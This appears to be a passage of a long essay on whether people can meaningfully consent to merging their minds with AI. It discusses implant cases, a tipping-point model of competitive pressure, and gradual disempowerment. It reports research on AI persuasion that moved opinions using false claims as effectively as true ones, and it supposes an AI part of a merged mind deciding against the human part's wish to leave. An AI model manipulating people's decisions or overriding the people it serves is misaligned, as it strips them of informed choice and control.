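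Consent may also require less than Paul's argument assumes. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, point out that serious illness, childbirth and mastectomy can also change people deeply, and they don't think a patient's consent to an implant is invalid because she doesn't know what it will be like. People can agree to something unknown if they understand that it is unknown. Noland Arbaugh volunteered for Neuralink's first implant, which Vance notes would by definition be the worst the company ever made. He hoped the experiment would help other people, and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. Paul's own solution is similar, since she thinks a person can rationally choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become.

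This is a good answer for someone who wants to find out. It doesn't help someone who merges because a company has told her she will be better off, since nobody could yet know that. In the most radical mergers, nobody could even tell her whether she would survive. In 2025 *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* called for a halt to implants for healthy people until researchers properly understand the effects on the mind. Researchers could still study those effects in volunteers who have a medical reason for an implant, but they will learn little from them about much deeper mergers.

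### Two implants whose makers ran short of money

Rita Leggett, another Australian with epilepsy, had once broken her jaw so badly in a seizure that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. In November 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne gave her an experimental implant made by NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and computers learned the patterns that came before her seizures. A unit she carried then showed a red light about fifteen minutes before a seizure. The first warning came at the hairdresser's, and she had time to get home to bed. Later she took medication whenever the light came on, and she stopped having seizures.

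The device was remarkably effective for three of the ten patients who completed the trial, including Leggett. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017), six of the fifteen people who had received it describe living with it. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one ignored its warnings. "Patient 6", whose words closely match Leggett's, said that the device had been "like an alien at first" but "it became me", and that with it she had found herself.

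NeuroVista had spent $70 million by 2013, when it ran out of funding and closed. Nobody would be there to help if the battery died or a lead broke, so the implant had to come out. Leggett felt that she had left part of herself behind, and six years later she wept when a journalist asked her about it. She had received no counselling. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with one participant, evidently Leggett. It reports lasting trauma and argues that the removal took away abilities she had gained from the device and may have infringed her rights.

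Zhao and Lin call this removal non-voluntary. The New Yorker gives a milder account, in which the people involved sympathized with Leggett and let her keep the implant as long as possible. Both descriptions can be accurate. She freely chose to join the trial, but she had no control over its end, even if everyone treated her well.

Galvin was in the same trial and hated the device. Its light flashed almost constantly, so she assumed it was faulty, but she was having more than 100 small seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known. She told Lawler it was as if there were somebody in her head "and it's not me". She became depressed, felt that nobody at the company took her complaints seriously, and was greatly relieved when the device came out. She could learn the most important fact about her life with the implant only by having it, which is the problem Paul described. Gilbert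 and his co-authors suggested in 2017 that, until researchers know more, doctors may refuse such implants to people who already struggle to accept their illness.

The Argus II, a retinal implant from Second Sight, gave blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people received it, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Second Sight's website had called the implants "ever-improving", but the company began phasing them out in 2019. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, it stopped offering upgrades in March 2020, when it announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees.

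Terry Byland, the only person to have a Second Sight implant in each eye, had helped test the technology and spoken publicly for the company. Hot Air's *Their bionic eyes are now obsolete and unsupported* (2022) recounts how he learned second-hand that the company had abandoned the product. Another user, Ross Doerr, says in Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* that the company contacted none of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020. Without support, any fault could permanently end a user's artificial sight. Science Friday describes how Barbara Campbell's implant had once beeped and shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and the patches of light and dark she had been seeing vanished. Users could keep a device that might fail or interfere with an MRI scan, or have surgery to remove it.

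These patients could all leave the arrangement, but they couldn't make the company continue it. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what responsibility a company has for the continued function of devices that become part of people. If it has any, people need to know before the operation who will pay for repairs if the company fails, and for how long.

Current practice often leaves unclear what happens to a brain implant when a study ends or a participant withdraws. Some trials' consent forms say that researchers will remove the device when the study ends. Zhao and Lin cite a study of 23 researchers and 21 patients that found no clear standard on whether participants should keep their implants. China approved an invasive brain interface for routine clinical use in March 2026. Chinese guidelines let research participants withdraw at any time but don't explain what happens to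 the implant if they do. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant but has no matching provision for keeping one. In 2025 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, called for continued care after research ends, but its recommendation contains no concrete procedure for providing it.

Losing an implant is not always as painful as it was for Leggett. Ian Burkhart, an American, had an implant that helped him close his paralyzed hand. He lost it in 2021, when funding for his trial ran out after seven and a half years. He was sad and would like another, but he had only ever used the implant in the laboratory, and his scalp had become infected around the connector.

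### Who may revoke consent after a change

Zhao and Lin separate consent to receiving an implant from consent to losing it. They argue that even if a participant validly agreed at the start that doctors would later remove the device, that agreement shouldn't settle the matter once she depends on it or experiences it as part of herself. They also want leaving a study and giving up the implant to be separate decisions, and they would normally let such a participant keep it if that was safe and someone could maintain it.

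They focus on people who want to stay connected to a device. A merger could also produce the opposite conflict, in which the earlier person wanted a way out and the later one doesn't. Existing law and medical practice offer three models.

| Arrangement | When it applies | Whose wishes prevail | Difficulty in a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary withdrawal | Whenever the person changes her mind | The present person's | The merger may have changed her mind for her |
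| Advance directive | After she loses capacity | The earlier person's | The merged person may reason better than before |
| Self-binding contract | When a change of mind that she foresaw occurs | The earlier person's, over the present one's objection | It could trap a competent person or force her out |

A person uses an advance directive to tell doctors what to do if she can no longer decide. It doesn't normally override her if she is competent and has changed her mind, so it wouldn't bind a merged person who could still understand and weigh her situation.

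A self-binding contract, or Ulysses contract, is meant to let a person's earlier consent override her later refusal. It is named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some people with bipolar disorder ask doctors in advance to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. This makes sense because the episode impairs judgment and then passes, after which the patient can say whether she still approves. A merger might be permanent, and a neutral party could not easily show that the person's judgment was worse after merging than before.

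A contract to merge with an AI should never be binding if it forbids leaving, because someone wrongly held has no remedy, while someone wrongly released may be able to rejoin. A contract that requires a woman to leave the merger after a year is harder to judge. If doctors enforced it over her competent objection, they would be repeating what happened to Rita Leggett, whose brain implant was removed against her wishes, and using her signature to justify it. But if they ignored the contract, an AI that had changed her mind about leaving could keep her. A reasonable compromise would let the contract impose a pause and an independent review, after which she would decide.

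In some mergers it would be unclear who could decide to leave. If the AI did most of the reasoning, the combined system might decide to stay merged while its human part wanted to leave. The right to leave therefore has to belong to the human part alone, even if the rest of the system judges that leaving would be foolish. If a merger left no distinct human part, nobody could exercise that right, and the decision to enter would be final whatever the contract said.

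### Approval given afterwards

Advocates may answer that merged people will be glad they merged. How much this would prove depends on whether they would be glad even if the merger had been bad for them. Suppose half of all mergers of a certain kind are good for the people who enter them, and 95 percent of people in good mergers approve afterwards. If only 20 percent of people in bad mergers approve, then a person's approval raises the chance that her merger was good for her from 50 percent to about 83 percent. But if the merger changes people so that 95 percent approve even when it was bad for them, her approval is no evidence, however sincere, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

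This kind of approval can arise without anyone tampering with a brain. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a woman who had a child as a teenager and is now glad she did, because she loves him. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to consider waiting. Merged people might likewise love abilities and companions that they would never have missed if they hadn't merged.

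Later approval of a merger counts for more if the merger could not easily have caused it. The NeuroVista device recorded brain activity and sent nothing back to the brain, and Galvin's reaction shows that it didn't make everyone approve. Leggett still praised the device years after losing it, when it could no longer influence her. She could also point to the end of her seizures, a benefit she had wanted before the operation.

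The best evidence that a merger is worthwhile would be testimony from someone who had left it, recovered her ability to live without it and still judged it worthwhile by the standards she held before she entered. Missing the merger would be weaker evidence, because people also miss what they have become dependent on. Such testimony is impossible if nobody can leave.

### When the adviser wants a yes

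People deciding whether to merge will probably ask an AI for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

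Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

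The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

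AI also increased how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Persuasion need not be manipulation, and a doctor who gives a patient many relevant facts is doing what informed consent requires. But it is worrying that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was false, and false claims were as likely as true ones to go with a feeling of having learned a lot. Someone could therefore feel well informed after a conversation about merging even if much of what she heard was false.

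AI can influence people without arguing with them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. They argued for that side more often than people who wrote without help, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved towards it. An assistant that helped someone write out her reasons for and against merging could have the same effect.

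When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again, a median of ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This supports a waiting period of some months before an irreversible procedure, though the follow-up doesn't show how quickly the effect faded. Waiting would help much less if the person kept talking to the same AI every day. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and people may be harder to persuade about surgery on their own brains.

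The problem is worst when the adviser's maker would profit from the person's consent. OpenAI runs a widely used chatbot and has invested in Merge Labs, so if Merge Labs ever sells a brain interface, some people will ask OpenAI's chatbot whether to get one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans to bias the answer, but a customer would struggle to tell if it did. English courts have long handled a similar problem by presuming undue influence when someone in a position of trust gains from a transaction that is hard to explain otherwise. Evidence of independent advice can help to rebut the presumption.

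Consent given on an interested party's advice still has some value, since the advice may be right. But a person learns something from a recommendation to merge only if the adviser would have recommended against merging had that been better for her. She can't check this by asking the adviser, so she needs a second source that gains nothing from her decision, and another copy of the same AI would not count.

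### Consent to a gradual merger

All of this assumes that someone asks the person to decide. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports Sam Altman's suggestion that merging might start with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". People don't formally consent to friendships. A user might agree to each new feature, correctly judging that it makes little difference, without ever agreeing to the dependence that the features together create.

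Suppose a woman would want to reconsider if a system had taken over a fifth of the decisions she used to make. Each monthly update transfers to the system one percent of the decisions she still makes. After 22 updates she still makes just over 80 percent of her original decisions, and the 23rd takes her past her limit. A rule that compared each month only with the month before would never prompt her to reconsider, because each change is only one percent. So a rule for consent to gradual merging has to measure change from a fixed starting point.

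Zhao and Lin propose asking implant users to renew their consent when they gain reliable control of the device, when it begins to affect their daily lives or sense of self, when the trial nears its end, and whenever they say they want to keep or remove it. These moments suit a device whose purpose stays the same. If a system keeps gaining new functions, the total change since the start should also prompt a decision about whether to renew consent.

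At each of these points, the person should get advice from someone who doesn't sell the system and isn't part of it. She should also spend some time with it switched off, to compare the two conditions and see whether she can still manage alone. The provider should have to show that she can still leave, and that money is set aside for removal or continued support if the company fails. If she doesn't reply, the next stage shouldn't begin. Continued use, which software companies often treat as agreement, is weak evidence of consent from someone who can no longer stop.

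Pauses would not suit everyone. Leggett could have injured herself during a week without warnings, and Casey would lose his main way of communicating. For people like them, a pause might mean switching off only the functions that make suggestions.

Staged consent has a weakness that these rules don't remove. The first four stages will have influenced the woman who decides about the fifth, and she may accept something she would have refused at the beginning. Before starting, she could write down which outcomes she would refuse and why. The note shouldn't bind her, but she should have to read it at every stage and explain to an independent adviser what has changed. If she has learned that a feared side effect doesn't occur, she has a good reason to go on. If she has simply stopped caring about friends she once wanted to keep, the adviser should ask for a longer pause.

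A person merging gradually with AI might reach a step that nobody can reverse, such as replacing brain tissue that will not grow back. That step might be no larger than the ones before it, but after it she could no longer withdraw completely. She should therefore decide about it as if she were agreeing to the whole merger at once.

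## Free choice under competitive pressure

A person can understand a merger, face no threats, take independent advice and still join only because everyone around her has. Suppose an accountant's rivals have joined their minds to AI and now do a week's work in an hour. She will lose her clients unless she does the same. Her consent could meet every medical standard even though she, and perhaps her rivals, would prefer that none of them had merged.

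### Threats, need and missing alternatives

A company that offers to upload a dying man if it can own his work for the next century exploits him without coercing him. It isn't threatening him, since he would die anyway and may gain by accepting, but it uses his need to get terms he would refuse if he were well. The remedy for coercion is to forbid the threat, but forbidding this offer would leave him to die, so a better remedy is to limit the terms.

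Nobody threatens the accountant, and nobody necessarily profits from her weakness. Her old way of life no longer earns her a living, and only a new alternative would help her.

Philosophers disagree about whether the accountant's choice is voluntary. Robert Nozick imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on how attractive each person is. They pair off in order of attractiveness until the last woman can only marry the last man or stay single. Nozick held that she still chooses voluntarily, because the others had every right to marry as they did. Serena Olsaretti has argued that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, no matter who removed the other options. Nozick's view fits our reluctance to blame the accountant's rivals. But even if nobody has wronged her, the result may be one that nobody wanted.

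### A tipping point

A simple model shows how. Let *x* be the share of people who have merged, from 0 to 1. Everyone values staying apart at 10 − 8*x* and merging at 7 − 2*x*. The value of staying apart falls as *x* rises because work, prices and public services increasingly suit merged people. The value of merging also falls, because merged people compete with each other.

At the start, staying apart is worth 10 and merging is worth 7, so nobody gains by going first. If *x* is the share of people who have merged, the two options are equal when 10 − 8*x* = 7 − 2*x*, or *x* = 0.5. Past that point everyone still outside gains by joining, so they all join and end up with 5 instead of the 10 they had at the start.

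Now suppose merged people help each other, so that merging is worth 7 + 5*x*. The tipping point falls to 3/13, or about 0.23, and those who join end up with 12.

| Share merged | Staying apart | Merging, harmful version | Merging, beneficial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6.5 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5.5 | 10.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

In both versions, the last person outside has only 2, so pressure to join doesn't prove that the result is bad. The pressure is greater in the beneficial version, where the last person gains 10 by joining, compared with 3 in the harmful one. People today face enormous pressure to learn to read, and few regret it. The two versions differ in how life changes for people who have already merged. As others join, it gets worse in the harmful version and better in the beneficial one, though it doesn't pass the original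 10 until 60 percent have merged.

Leaving the merger is as hard as staying out of it. Once everyone has merged in the harmful version, a person who leaves alone is worse off, dropping from 5 to 2. More than half would have to leave together for leaving to make them better off.

Whoever can get the first group over the threshold decides for the rest. Suppose a company pays each early joiner a single sum to cover the difference between merging and staying out when she joins. In the harmful version, the first person needs 3, someone who joins when a quarter have merged needs 1.5, and nobody after the halfway point needs anything. In a population of 1,000, the company would spend about 750, while the population's combined loss would be 5,000. A beneficial merger would cost the company only about 350, but it might choose the harmful one if that were more profitable.

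Persuasion might take even less effort, since telling people that a merger is inevitable could help bring it about. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people in the model who expect everyone else to merge have a reason to merge at once.

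Real people differ, and some would merge first without payment, such as a paralyzed man who would benefit from an implant immediately. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that such differences can determine how many people join. If the first of 100 people joins regardless, the second joins once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, all 100 join. If the second person instead waits for two others, only one person ever joins. The two groups want almost the same things, so the number who join is poor evidence of what most members want.

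### Selection for productive minds

Over longer periods, competition can also change what kinds of people exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two bad outcomes. In one, uploaded people replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better, until nothing conscious remains. In the other, minds stay conscious, but those that only work outcompete those that spend time on play, art, humor and love. Bostrom suggests that such traits may have spread partly because they displayed a person's quality to others. If a simple test could certify a mind's abilities, these displays would waste resources.

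Robin Hanson describes a society of uploaded workers in *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers could copy a good worker at will, so wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy. Most workers would descend from a few hundred unusually productive humans and would work most of their waking hours. Hanson thinks many of them would find their lives worthwhile and biological humans could live on their investments, and he doesn't regard this outcome as a catastrophe.

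Each worker in Hanson's society might sincerely consent to being copied. But people who refuse leave no copies, so a later survey would find almost universal consent even if most of humanity had refused at the start.

Uploads who only work can come to dominate a population without anyone dying or changing their mind. Suppose 99 percent of uploads value leisure and grow in number by 2 percent a year, while the other 1 percent do nothing but work and grow by 5 percent. After 200 years the pure workers are 77 percent of the population, and after 300 years they are 98 percent. By then the leisured uploads have multiplied about 380-fold but lost nearly all their influence.

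Bostrom concluded that under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome, for example by taxing or subsidizing different ways of life. His argument depends on minds copying themselves quickly, so a population that can limit copying doesn't face the same pressure. Enforcing the limit everywhere would still take a powerful authority, which would raise the question of whether people had consented to it.

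### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process that needs neither uploads nor a power-seeking AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of national income and household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

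If AI does the work better, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. Workers and employers who expect AI to replace people stop investing in human skills, which makes replacement even more attractive. The change may look harmless at first. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic simulations, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

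Governments would then depend less on their citizens. States that live on oil revenue can ignore people whose taxes they don't need, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. It could pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that needed them less and less. Opting out could also become impossible in practice. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

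Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have very little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring it. Each decision to delegate to AI could be reasonable, yet together these decisions could weaken the institutions through which people change course.

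Merging people with AI would keep them involved in important work, but may not stop that work from drifting away from human values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but what they produce departs from the values of people working without AI, the drift happens while humans are still taking part. The same could happen with merged workers if those who defer to the AI outcompete those who overrule it.

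*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, disputes the conclusion that Kulveit and colleagues draw from their economic argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. Some humans would therefore stay rich, and rich consumers influence culture. The leaders of governments and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. The critic therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few humans. He thinks scenarios in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, and that a gradual loss of power would leave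 time to respond.

Defenders of the original argument can answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them can't earn more, as a worker could. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. The British tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend it. But English kings lost their power largely through rebellion and the fear of it, rather than through gradual and peaceful change, so the example supports the argument less than it seems to.

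The critic's own attempt to strengthen the argument is more persuasive. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt the leaders' systems for customers. People want assistants that flatter them and give them an advantage over their neighbors, and they gradually adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AI. Those who want honest assistants can still buy them, but they deploy less AI and their share of the economy shrinks.

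On the evidence so far, the critic has shown that total human disempowerment isn't the likely result if AI is well aligned. But if a few owners keep control, most people, including the accountant, still lose the means to live without merging with AI.

Jedlička makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. People notice what is happening to them and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck for rules on AI in 2023. Skilled professionals may organize better than earlier workers could. Countries also differ, so a merger could spread in one and stall in another.

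This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline. In the tipping model, resistance could keep the merged share below the threshold. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form an opposing bloc. Resistance also works best early, because opponents lose resources as the merged share grows.

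### Do people want brain implants?

The best-known survey on implants for healthy people suggests that most Americans would dislike the choice but expect to face it anyway. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults in autumn 2021 and published the results in March 2022. It asked them about a chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. ETCentric's *Pew Research Finds Americans Suspicious of AI and Biotech* reports that 78 percent would not want one, 20 percent would, and 56 percent thought widespread use would be bad for society.

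Yet six in ten said most people would feel pressure to get a chip if use became widespread, and 38 percent disagreed, according to the Pew Research Center. Together, these figures imply that more than a third of adults both didn't want an implant and expected most people to feel pressure to have one. They don't show how many would give in to that pressure.

*Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reports more enthusiasm, with six in ten willing to consider a chip they could turn on and off. This is hard to reconcile with the 78 percent who didn't want one, though people may find a device more acceptable with an off switch and still not want it. Both results suggest that control over the device matters a great deal to people.

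In Pew's 2016 survey, which used similar but not identical wording, two-thirds of respondents thought they would not want a chip to improve their concentration. Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* still drew on answers from 2021 when Neuralink's first human implant was in the news in early 2024. Those answers come from one country, and because they predate both that implant and ChatGPT, they are weak evidence about opinion in 2026.

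### Can humanity as a whole consent?

In the harmful version of the model, every person agrees to merge, but humanity never decides as a group. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It applies this definition to groups as well as individuals, and notes that a group can lose control because its members can't come together to choose a goal. People who each join because the others have joined lack control in this way. They would all have preferred to stay at 10, but nobody had a way to choose that for everyone.

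If competition would push everyone into a merger that left them all worse off, a vote would let them reject it together, and they would do so unanimously. A vote would work less well if people's interests differed. If merging made 60 percent of people slightly better off and ruined the other 40 percent, a majority could approve it. People usually accept losing a vote partly because they may win the next one. An irreversible merger would remove that chance, and one that changed what voters wanted could make the next vote meaningless.

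Uploading would also make it unclear who could vote. An upload who made a million copies of herself could outvote a city. Giving the copies one vote between them would prevent this, but after a few years of separate lives they might have become different people.

A veto for everyone would protect minorities better, but with eight billion people somebody would always object. One person could then stop a paralyzed stranger from getting an implant, or demand payment for dropping the objection. Under the UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, states may not relocate these peoples without their free, prior and informed consent. This is a middle position that lets a community refuse a change that would end its way of life, without giving it a veto over how everyone else lives.

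For mergers, this suggests that the approval required should depend on how much the change affects other people. A medical implant would need only the patient's consent, while a change that made unmerged life impossible would need much broader approval, such as large majorities in many countries, and protection for those who voted against it. Even with these safeguards, it would be a political decision that some of the people affected had not consented to.

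Parents sometimes have to make such decisions before a child can. A cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve directly, usually helps a deaf child most with spoken language if she gets it in her first few years, so waiting until she can decide would lose much of the benefit. But some deaf people object that hearing parents are choosing for a child who could thrive in sign language, and that each such choice shrinks the community she might have joined. If brains merged more easily with AI in early childhood, parents would face the same conflict with much more at stake. They could more easily justify a merger the child could later reverse than one that settled what she would value.

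Later generations can't consent to a merger or to its absence. Many will exist only because of the choice we make, so they couldn't say that a different choice would have been better for them. It makes more sense to ask whether they could live well and whether they could change the arrangement. If they could realistically undo the merger, they would be in much the same position as people who inherit a constitution they can amend.

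### A right to stay unmerged

If markets won't protect people who refuse to merge, government will eventually have to, as Dean Ball concludes in Hyperdimensional. Suppose that, in the model, such protection reduced the losses of people outside, so that staying apart was worth 10 − 3*x*. The harmful merger would then never reach a tipping point, because even the last person outside would have 7 and could get only 5 by joining. The beneficial merger would still spread once three-eighths of people had merged.

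Someone would have to pay for this protection. If merged people paid through taxes, the threshold for the beneficial merger would rise to about 0.62, so the protection could delay a good merger or stop it from starting. That risk seems worth accepting to block a bad merger, as long as people can't tell in advance which kind they face.

The protection would have to include land and energy as well as money. If an unmerged person's income rose by 3 percent a year while land prices rose by 10 percent, after 25 years her income would buy about a fifth as much land as before. A cash payment would therefore fail if AI outbid people for basic resources, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. She would need secure ownership of land, or a guaranteed quantity of food, power and housing. She would also need doctors, schools and banks that she could use without a merged mind.

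The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America who limit their use of modern technology, show that a minority can stay apart and grow. The law has helped them. Congress exempted many of them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them end their children's schooling after eighth grade. But they buy land at market prices, which have helped push many of them from farming into workshops and factories. In the schooling case, Justice William Douglas objected that the court had not heard from most of the children. A right to stay unmerged would raise the same concern, so it would have to let the children of unmerged families join the merger when they grew up.

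Defense is harder to provide. The Amish are pacifists who rely on the police and armed forces of the country around them. People who hadn't merged might have to rely on AI systems they couldn't understand or resist, which would leave them exposed to whoever controlled those systems. They would at least need inspectors they trusted, and several independent protectors rather than one.

An equal vote wouldn't protect unmerged people for long either. If they became 2 percent of the population, they would lose every vote in which merged people disagreed with them. They would need a narrow veto over changes to their land, their supplies and the right itself, but they shouldn't be able to use it to stop others from merging.

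All of this depends on merged people and AI systems keeping a promise they could break. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Supreme Court did not rule until 1980 that the government owed compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) explains why institutions might fail unmerged people in a similar way. As AI stops depending on humans, the gains from dealing with them shrink to nothing, which weakens the reason to honor old arrangements. The paper concedes that laws would be enough if they still bound the powerful after people had lost their leverage. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, but people have the best chance of securing such laws before the tipping point, while most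 voters are still unmerged and the economy still needs them.

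## What companies, states and AI systems would want from a merger

A party to a merger could honor its terms for years and then stop when it no longer needed the other side. Whether it would stop depends largely on why it wanted the merger. Motive also matters before then, because no agreement covers every situation. For example, a company might promise to maintain a woman's brain implant for ten years, and in the fourth year its engineers might find that the recordings also reveal her moods. If the contract doesn't mention moods, a company that wants to treat her illness might tell her doctor, while one that makes its money from advertising might sell the information, and neither would be breaking the agreement.

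A company or an AI system may not want things the way a person does. Chin and colleagues point out that a group that sets goals can contain smaller groups with their own goals, so a founder may hope to cure paralysis while the investors hope for a return. Here, a company or an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably acts to bring it about, even when circumstances change.

### Why people promote merging

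The least controversial motive is to restore lost abilities. Researchers have done this with an implant that lets a man with ALS speak. Once he can speak, they have no medical reason to connect him more closely to a machine. They still have a reason to keep his implant working when nobody profits from it, but good intentions didn't help Second Sight's customers after the company ran short of money.

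Some people want to escape death. Torres reports that Sam Altman has signed up with Nectome, a startup, to have his brain uploaded when he dies. Nobody can upload a brain yet, and Nectome planned to preserve brains chemically in the hope that someone could read them later. A promoter with this motive would be satisfied by a technology that worked for him, even if nobody else could afford it.

Altman also wants people to keep pace with AI. Truthdig quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2016 that "we need to level up humans". Unlike the wish to restore speech, this aim has no natural end, since every improvement in AI gives people a reason to connect more deeply. Someone who merged to keep up would also have a reason to leave behind any human partner who slowed them down.

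Companies can also profit from a merger. In announcing its stake in Merge Labs, OpenAI said that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express their intent. It expects brain interfaces to let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI", and it hopes Merge Labs' work will lead to products. Customers may benefit, but a company that sells AI also gains when people use more of it. An interface that interprets intent has to process brain signals, which could be valuable to its maker. In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, reviewed 30 companies that sell consumer devices for reading the brain and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' brain data without meaningful limits. Companies will tend to use whatever data their contracts don't protect, and to end services that stop making money.

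States want military or national advantage. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a program to develop brain interfaces for able-bodied service members and named control of drones and cyber defenses as possible uses. In 2025 seven Chinese government departments published a plan for breakthroughs in brain interfaces by 2027 and an internationally competitive industry by 2030. An army with this motive might treat an interface as equipment and a soldier's consent as part of her duty. When she left the service, the army might refuse to let her keep secret technology in her head, even if it had no further use for the interface.

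Most promoters have more than one of these motives. Neuralink treats paralyzed people now and hopes to sell implants to healthy people later. The two aims now support each other, because the company needs patients to test its devices. They would conflict if it could earn far more from millions of healthy customers than from maintaining old implants for a few thousand patients, and we can't tell from today's implant which aim the company would then put first.

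### The worthy successor

A few people promote advanced AI because they think digital minds should eventually take humanity's place. The best-known label for this hope, the "worthy successor", comes from Daniel Faggella, an American writer and podcaster. In *Benjamin Bratton*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, he introduces the series as an inquiry into "what's after man" and how people should define and create such a successor. Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes a meeting of AI researchers and transhumanists on the same idea, an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give up control to it. Transhumanists favor using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.

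In his essays, Faggella describes a worthy successor as a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. A machine that felt nothing and covered the planet with factories would not qualify, and he doesn't think an AI deserves the future merely because it could seize it. He has also argued for international governance of advanced AI instead of a race to build it.

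His view appeals to the widely held idea that lives matter because of what they contain. If other minds could experience and achieve far more than we can, then keeping the future for humans looks like favoritism. Hendrycks answers that some favoritism is justified. He imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into pleasure thousands of times more intense than any human's. Most people would see the sale as a betrayal, because a mayor acts for the people of Chicago and not for whoever could enjoy the money most. Hendrycks argues that digital strangers who share almost none of our history and relationships have a similarly weak claim to replace us. His argument leaves room for successors that had lived among people for generations.

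Faggella's standard also raises a practical problem, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. People could hand over the future to a machine that only behaved as if it were conscious.

People who hope for a successor to humanity could see a merger as a useful stage toward one. They would support the human part as long as it helped the combined mind develop. If the agreement didn't settle a conflict between the human and AI parts, they would tend to favor the more capable one.

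### Is merging extinction under another name?

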